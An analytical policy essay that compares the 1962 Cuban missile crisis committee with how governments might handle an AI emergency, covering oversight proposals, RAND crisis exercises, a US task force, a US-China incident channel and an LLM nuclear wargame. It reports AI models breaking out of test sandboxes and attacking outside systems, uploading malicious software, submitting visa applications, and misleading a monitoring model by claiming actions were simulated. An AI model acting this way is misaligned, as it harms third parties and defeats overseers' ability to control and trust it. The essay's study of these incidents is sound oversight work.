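That is a lot of power for an official in the Commerce Department, and it might not survive a false alarm, because cabinet secretaries who had dropped everything for one would be slower to come the next time. The plan reserves the power for time-sensitive threats but does not explain how sure of a threat the director would have to be before using it.

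FAS proposed enlarging CAISI, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The enlarged centre would need $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, and would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. It would also have its own computing cluster, which could be as small as 128 to 512 advanced chips. Some tests require a copy of the model itself, so the cluster would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. FAS wanted all this working by early 2027.

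Even then the centre would depend on what companies chose to show it. The CIA could photograph Cuba without Khrushchev's permission, but an AI company may be the only one able to observe its own systems. The plan builds on CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies, and proposes only that the White House study whether the government needs stronger powers. It mentions as one possibility compulsory incident reports backed by subpoenas, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

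### RAND's rehearsals of the meeting

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate how a Principals Committee meeting might go in an AI crisis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux, et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The paper doesn't invoke the ExComm, though the players do a similar job.

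Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen players act as cabinet members, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who has convened them. They hear a briefing, question an expert, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and agree on what to recommend to the president. Then the scenario moves forward and they repeat the process. RAND sets the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that the world has otherwise barely changed.

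In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, because their response depended on it. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system acting by itself, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the system spread. A government would find it hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

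The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the fear of a second attack pushed them towards more aggressive, even disruptive, responses. Taylor and Bundy had argued for an air strike under similar pressure.

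The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group now wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All four also thought they needed other countries, including China. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some players wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the country's recovery.

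Smith and colleagues were mainly looking for what the players wished they had, and the list is long:

- a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin, which might require help from AI companies because most of the experts work there;
- a way to shut down particular machines or networks without shutting down everything, and a list of which infrastructure to disconnect first;
- backups for systems such as finance, food and health care;
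- communications that the agents could not have compromised;
- an existing back channel to Beijing about rogue AI;
- rules of engagement for an opponent that is not a person or a state.

The list is the most useful result, because several groups identified the same needs. The players' choices are weaker evidence of what a real government would do. Across the four runs, current or former government principals filled only seven of the fifty seats, government staff filled ten, and analysts filled the rest. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs and wants many more runs before judging which policies work best.

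The format leaves out some of what mattered most in 1962. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so no opponent reacts to the players' advice, and a bad recommendation in the first turn cannot make the second turn worse. Two hours is also too short for people to go away and criticize each other's plans, as Kennedy's advisers did between 16 and 20 October. Because the president is not in the room, an exercise like this could reproduce the ExComm's resistance to the missile trade but not Kennedy's decision to make it anyway.

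Robot Insurgency can now be compared with real incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It did far less damage than occurred in the RAND scenario. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that OpenAI and other companies disclosed several similar breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. RAND's players got a confirmed culprit after one week, which now seems optimistic.

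### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States has had an official body for some of these problems since October 2026. The body was created after a White House event that slightly resembled the meeting in *The Scramble*. On 29 September, President Donald Trump hosted the heads of several AI companies for lunch, and the administration issued an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

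The accord is much milder than a Pacing Charter because its commitments don't require anyone to slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, writes that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to strengthen their internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight.

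Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it has four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a former venture capital executive; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Kennedy's advisers could not have consulted so widely because they worked in secret.

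Before it had formally met, the Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems and fix it immediately. It did so after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes.

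At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Michael took on building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

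| | ExComm, 1962 | Super Intelligence Force, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Thirteen regular members | Four named leaders |
| Access to the president | The president chaired it | The director of national intelligence chairs it |
| Task | Advise the president on getting Soviet missiles out of Cuba | Report on AI's risks and opportunities; set up incident reporting |
| Deadline | None on paper, but missile sites were becoming operational within days | 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027 |

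The White House AI Task Force resembles a policy review more than a crisis committee. It has about nine times as long to produce a report as the whole missile crisis lasted. One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

The Force's legal powers also look limited. Stan notes that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Nguyen expects the Force to offer voluntary guidance while the companies set up an organisation to regulate themselves. Nguyen expects it to consider only later whether the government needs enforcement powers written into law. It is unclear what the Force could do if a company reported a breach late.

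A crisis committee can still be effective with a weak legal footing, though. The ExComm's members could not have blockaded Cuba by themselves either, but their chairman, President Kennedy, commanded the Navy. For the Force to do the same job in an AI emergency, Trump would have to chair it or act quickly on Clayton's advice.

Since October the Force has kept working on how the government would hear about an emergency. Constantin reports that it met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for AI companies to report safety incidents. The 2015 law that protects businesses when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, which made the timing awkward. The Justice Department has meanwhile started its own Super Intelligence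 Task Force, which is meant to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

The Force may yet plan for an emergency. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, understand that its recommendations will cover both how companies report AI incidents and how Washington should respond. They want it to prepare for other safeguards failing, because they think the argument between safety and innovation is unlikely to be settled first. RAND's players similarly wanted a way to fight back against a rogue system, but found that their imaginary government didn't have one.

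## Which lessons carry over to an AI emergency

Kennedy's advisers had photographs of the missile sites within two days, and Kennedy, who chaired the group, commanded the forces that would respond. AI incidents have so far gone differently. Between January and July 2026, models made by Anthropic, a frontier AI company, broke into several real organisations' computer systems during security tests, and apparently nobody noticed for months. The harm was small, but Anthropic has published a fairly full account of who knew what and when, so the case can be compared with the missile crisis.

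### The 2026 test incidents

In each test, Anthropic's model Claude had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

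| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of one Claude model breaks into outside systems | Apparently nobody |
| April to July | Three other Claude models break into three organisations | Apparently nobody |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its own models' attack on Hugging Face | The public |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its test records and stops all its cybersecurity tests | Anthropic |
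| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three break-ins | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the victims, but cannot reach one of them | Those it reached |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces the three break-ins | The public |
| August | Anthropic finds the January break-in | Anthropic |
| 9 September | Anthropic announces the fourth break-in and revises its explanation | The public |

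Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, although the evidence was in its own records. Its July search covered roughly 141,000 test runs but missed a batch that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

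An ExComm could not have made any decisions during the break-ins because nobody knew about them. It would also have been too slow. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the run Anthropic considered the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's automatic defences removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

By 24 July a committee would have had something to discuss, but Anthropic had already stopped the tests. A committee meeting that day could have ordered other companies to stop similar tests and search their own records, which Anthropic only encouraged them to do. It could also have helped find the third victim and decided whether to tell the public or Beijing. These would have been sensible orders, though a competent agency could have given most of them without involving the president. Anthropic lists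 Irregular, the victims and the software library's staff among those it told in July, and mentions no government agency.

A committee would also have heard a reassuring explanation that understated the danger, as the ExComm's worst mistakes about Cuba did. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this more or less at face value. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. If a president had convened advisers on 24 July and taken six days to decide, as Kennedy did, they would have known of three of the four break-ins,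 and the better explanation would have arrived almost six weeks after the decision.

### Time and secrecy

Six days of secrecy gave Kennedy time to move from an air strike to a blockade. A president in an AI emergency would also have first instincts worth reconsidering, such as bombing a rival's data centre or ordering every large model shut down. Some secrecy is still possible. Anthropic chose when to announce the first three break-ins, and did so six days after identifying them.

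Other emergencies would not allow such an interval. If a laboratory's AI systems began improving themselves within hours, a rival government might have to respond before its advisers agreed on what was happening. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the attack is public from the start because people have died in Los Angeles.

An AI emergency could also develop too slowly to resemble 1962. A set of photographs alerted Kennedy to the crisis, and he could estimate how many days remained until the missiles were ready. Evidence that an AI system is becoming dangerous might instead build up over months of test results, each slightly worse than the last, with no single result bad enough to make anyone call a meeting. The threshold for calling a meeting, which the Federation of American Scientists' plan does not specify, might then matter more than how well the committee argued once it met.

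Secrecy can also keep other companies from finding similar problems of their own, a risk Kennedy did not face. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had just disclosed its problem publicly. If the White House had asked OpenAI to stay quiet for six days while it considered its options, Anthropic would probably have kept running the faulty tests. A government can avoid most of this risk by keeping its own deliberations secret while passing the technical warning to other companies at once, in confidence if necessary.

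### Who holds the evidence and the off switches

In 1962 the US government owned the spy planes that found the missiles and the ships that enforced the blockade, so Kennedy could learn about the missiles and act without a private company's help. The government's control was still imperfect, and on 27 October a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace.

In July 2026 Anthropic had both the records and the power to stop. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic could do all of this without the government's agreement or knowledge.

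One good reason to put the heads of the AI companies on the committee is that they can explain what their systems are doing and switch them off with a telephone call. They would also have interests to protect, as some members of the ExComm did. General Taylor spoke for the armed services that would have carried out the air strike he favoured, and Kennedy had learned at the Bay of Pigs to discount that sort of advice.

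But Taylor did not control the photographs. A company head would advise on whether to restrict a product while also deciding what the committee could find out about it. This would matter even if the head never lied. Anthropic's July explanation was more favorable to its models than its September one. The company blames haste, which is plausible. While training Mythos 5, it chose between two versions and released the one trained without some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. Staff had found that version much more usable, and the company's tests showed only a small decline in alignment. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. A committee that had asked in advance whether the model was safe would probably have heard that its test scores were about normal.

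However, a company with a stake in the outcome does not always want to carry on. Anthropic published the correction and the admission itself, and it wants the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way of slowing down together, which it says needs coordination between government and industry. If a company head asked for such a slowdown, a president might struggle to tell whether the request came from fear or from a hope of restraining competitors, and the company head might not be sure either.

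The heads of AI companies should probably attend as witnesses and leave before the committee decides. Janis recommended a similar role for outside experts. Hearing from several companies would help because competitors have reasons to correct one another. However, they might all play down a problem they shared.

The committee would also need someone to check what the companies told it. METR's investigation of the break-ins is a start. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can see records from outside the period of the break-ins, and employees may give it confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers also get employee-level access to internal systems. But the initial agreement runs for only eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

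Governments can also gather evidence by running their own tests. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The United States could also require companies to report more. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits and reporting of serious failures as part of a plan for enforceable federal standards.

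### Checking that the other side has stopped

Khrushchev could end the crisis by removing missiles that were large and had to leave by sea, where American aircraft could watch them go. A halt to AI development would leave nothing comparable to photograph. A government could hide a copy of a model on ordinary storage equipment, its researchers could keep looking for better algorithms, and a data centre that had stopped training a forbidden system might look from above like one doing permitted work. The data centre could also resume training within hours, whereas Khrushchev would have had to ship the missiles back across the Atlantic. Verifying the missiles' removal mainly meant confirming one departure, but inspectors of an AI pause would have to confirm every week, in America as well as China, that it was still going on.

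*The Scramble* relies on the argument that satellites and inspectors can watch the few data centres able to handle the largest training runs, because these are conspicuous and use enormous amounts of electricity.

Events in Cuba partly support this reply. The Americans never detected the nuclear warheads, but the settlement survived because they could watch the missiles, and the larger warheads could not reach American cities without missiles. Watching data centres might work in the same way if stopping the large training runs were enough to stop the danger.

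The comparison is weaker once a dangerous model exists. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a country could use a finished or stolen one in places that inspectors had no reason to visit. Inspecting large data centres therefore looks like a reasonable way to enforce a pause only before such a model exists. That favours an early agreement, although governments are less likely to be frightened enough to sign one at that stage.

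### The line to Beijing

Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the crisis, so their governments set up a hotline in 1963. The US and Chinese governments are trying to set up a similar link for AI before an emergency happens.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, their governments held what Roytburg (2026) calls their first AI dialogue (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

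After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting in November. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese say AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

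The channel was still a plan in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US work on it, said on 10 November that it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation while Xi wanted countries to cooperate on safety.

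Nobody has settled which incidents would count as an AI emergency. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, identifies the main disagreement as who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants equal treatment and does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. As of late September, China had not clearly said who would answer on its side.

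A fast line of communication would help most if the people using it already knew each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking before an emergency. Robert Kennedy's promise about the Jupiter missiles depended on something like this, because Dobrynin had to believe an assurance that nobody would write down.

But a government can pass on only what it knows. Even if the channel had existed in the spring of 2026, the White House could not have used it to warn Beijing about Anthropic's models, because Anthropic did not know what they had done. Beijing would depend on its own companies in the same way. Better reporting from companies to their own governments would therefore make the channel more useful.

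### Advice from AI

Kennedy's advisers were all people, but a similar committee today would probably also use AI systems to summarise intelligence, predict the other side's moves and suggest responses. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved in a simulated nuclear crisis.

Each model led a fictional nuclear power. Payne loosely based the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962, and their leaders resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and chastened by early foreign policy setbacks. Premier Beta is an experienced party man who likes dramatic gestures. Every model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

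On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a move with a more violent one and informed only the side whose move had changed, so the opponent could mistake an accident for a decision. Kennedy's advisers faced the same difficulty when a Soviet missile shot down the U-2.

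At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of those cases accidents introduced by the program had pushed GPT-5.2 further than it had chosen to go. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. When one side took a nuclear step, even if only a threat, the other reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

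GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games with no fixed end, it lost every match against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have misjudged how it behaved in a crisis.

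The game's rules explain some of the results that look alarming. The side that made the more violent move gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding brought a player little except a worse position. Players also had no minor concession to offer, like Kennedy's private promise about the Jupiters. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding firmly, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. No humans played the same scenarios, although Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

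The models were also playing leaders rather than advising them. A model that never concedes in a game may still be able to make an excellent case for conceding if a president asks for one, and Payne's results suggest that the president should ask. An AI adviser that behaved like Payne's players would have opposed the missile trade, which most of the ExComm was already advising Kennedy to reject.

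A committee might also rely on AI without knowing it. Huxiu retells a CNN report, based on four sources, about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Huxiu suspects that the scare led to the incident channel, because the talks that produced the channel began two days after CNN's story, but neither government has connected the two. If the account is right, staff should mark which of the committee's papers an AI system wrote, and a person should check the evidence behind them before anyone acts.

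Committees will be especially tempted to ask one AI system about another. Anthropic did this after the Mythos 5 break-in, giving the record to a model it uses to look for dangerous behaviour. The model flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on Mythos 5's written statements that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed those statements and left only Mythos 5's actions and their results, the model flagged about half.
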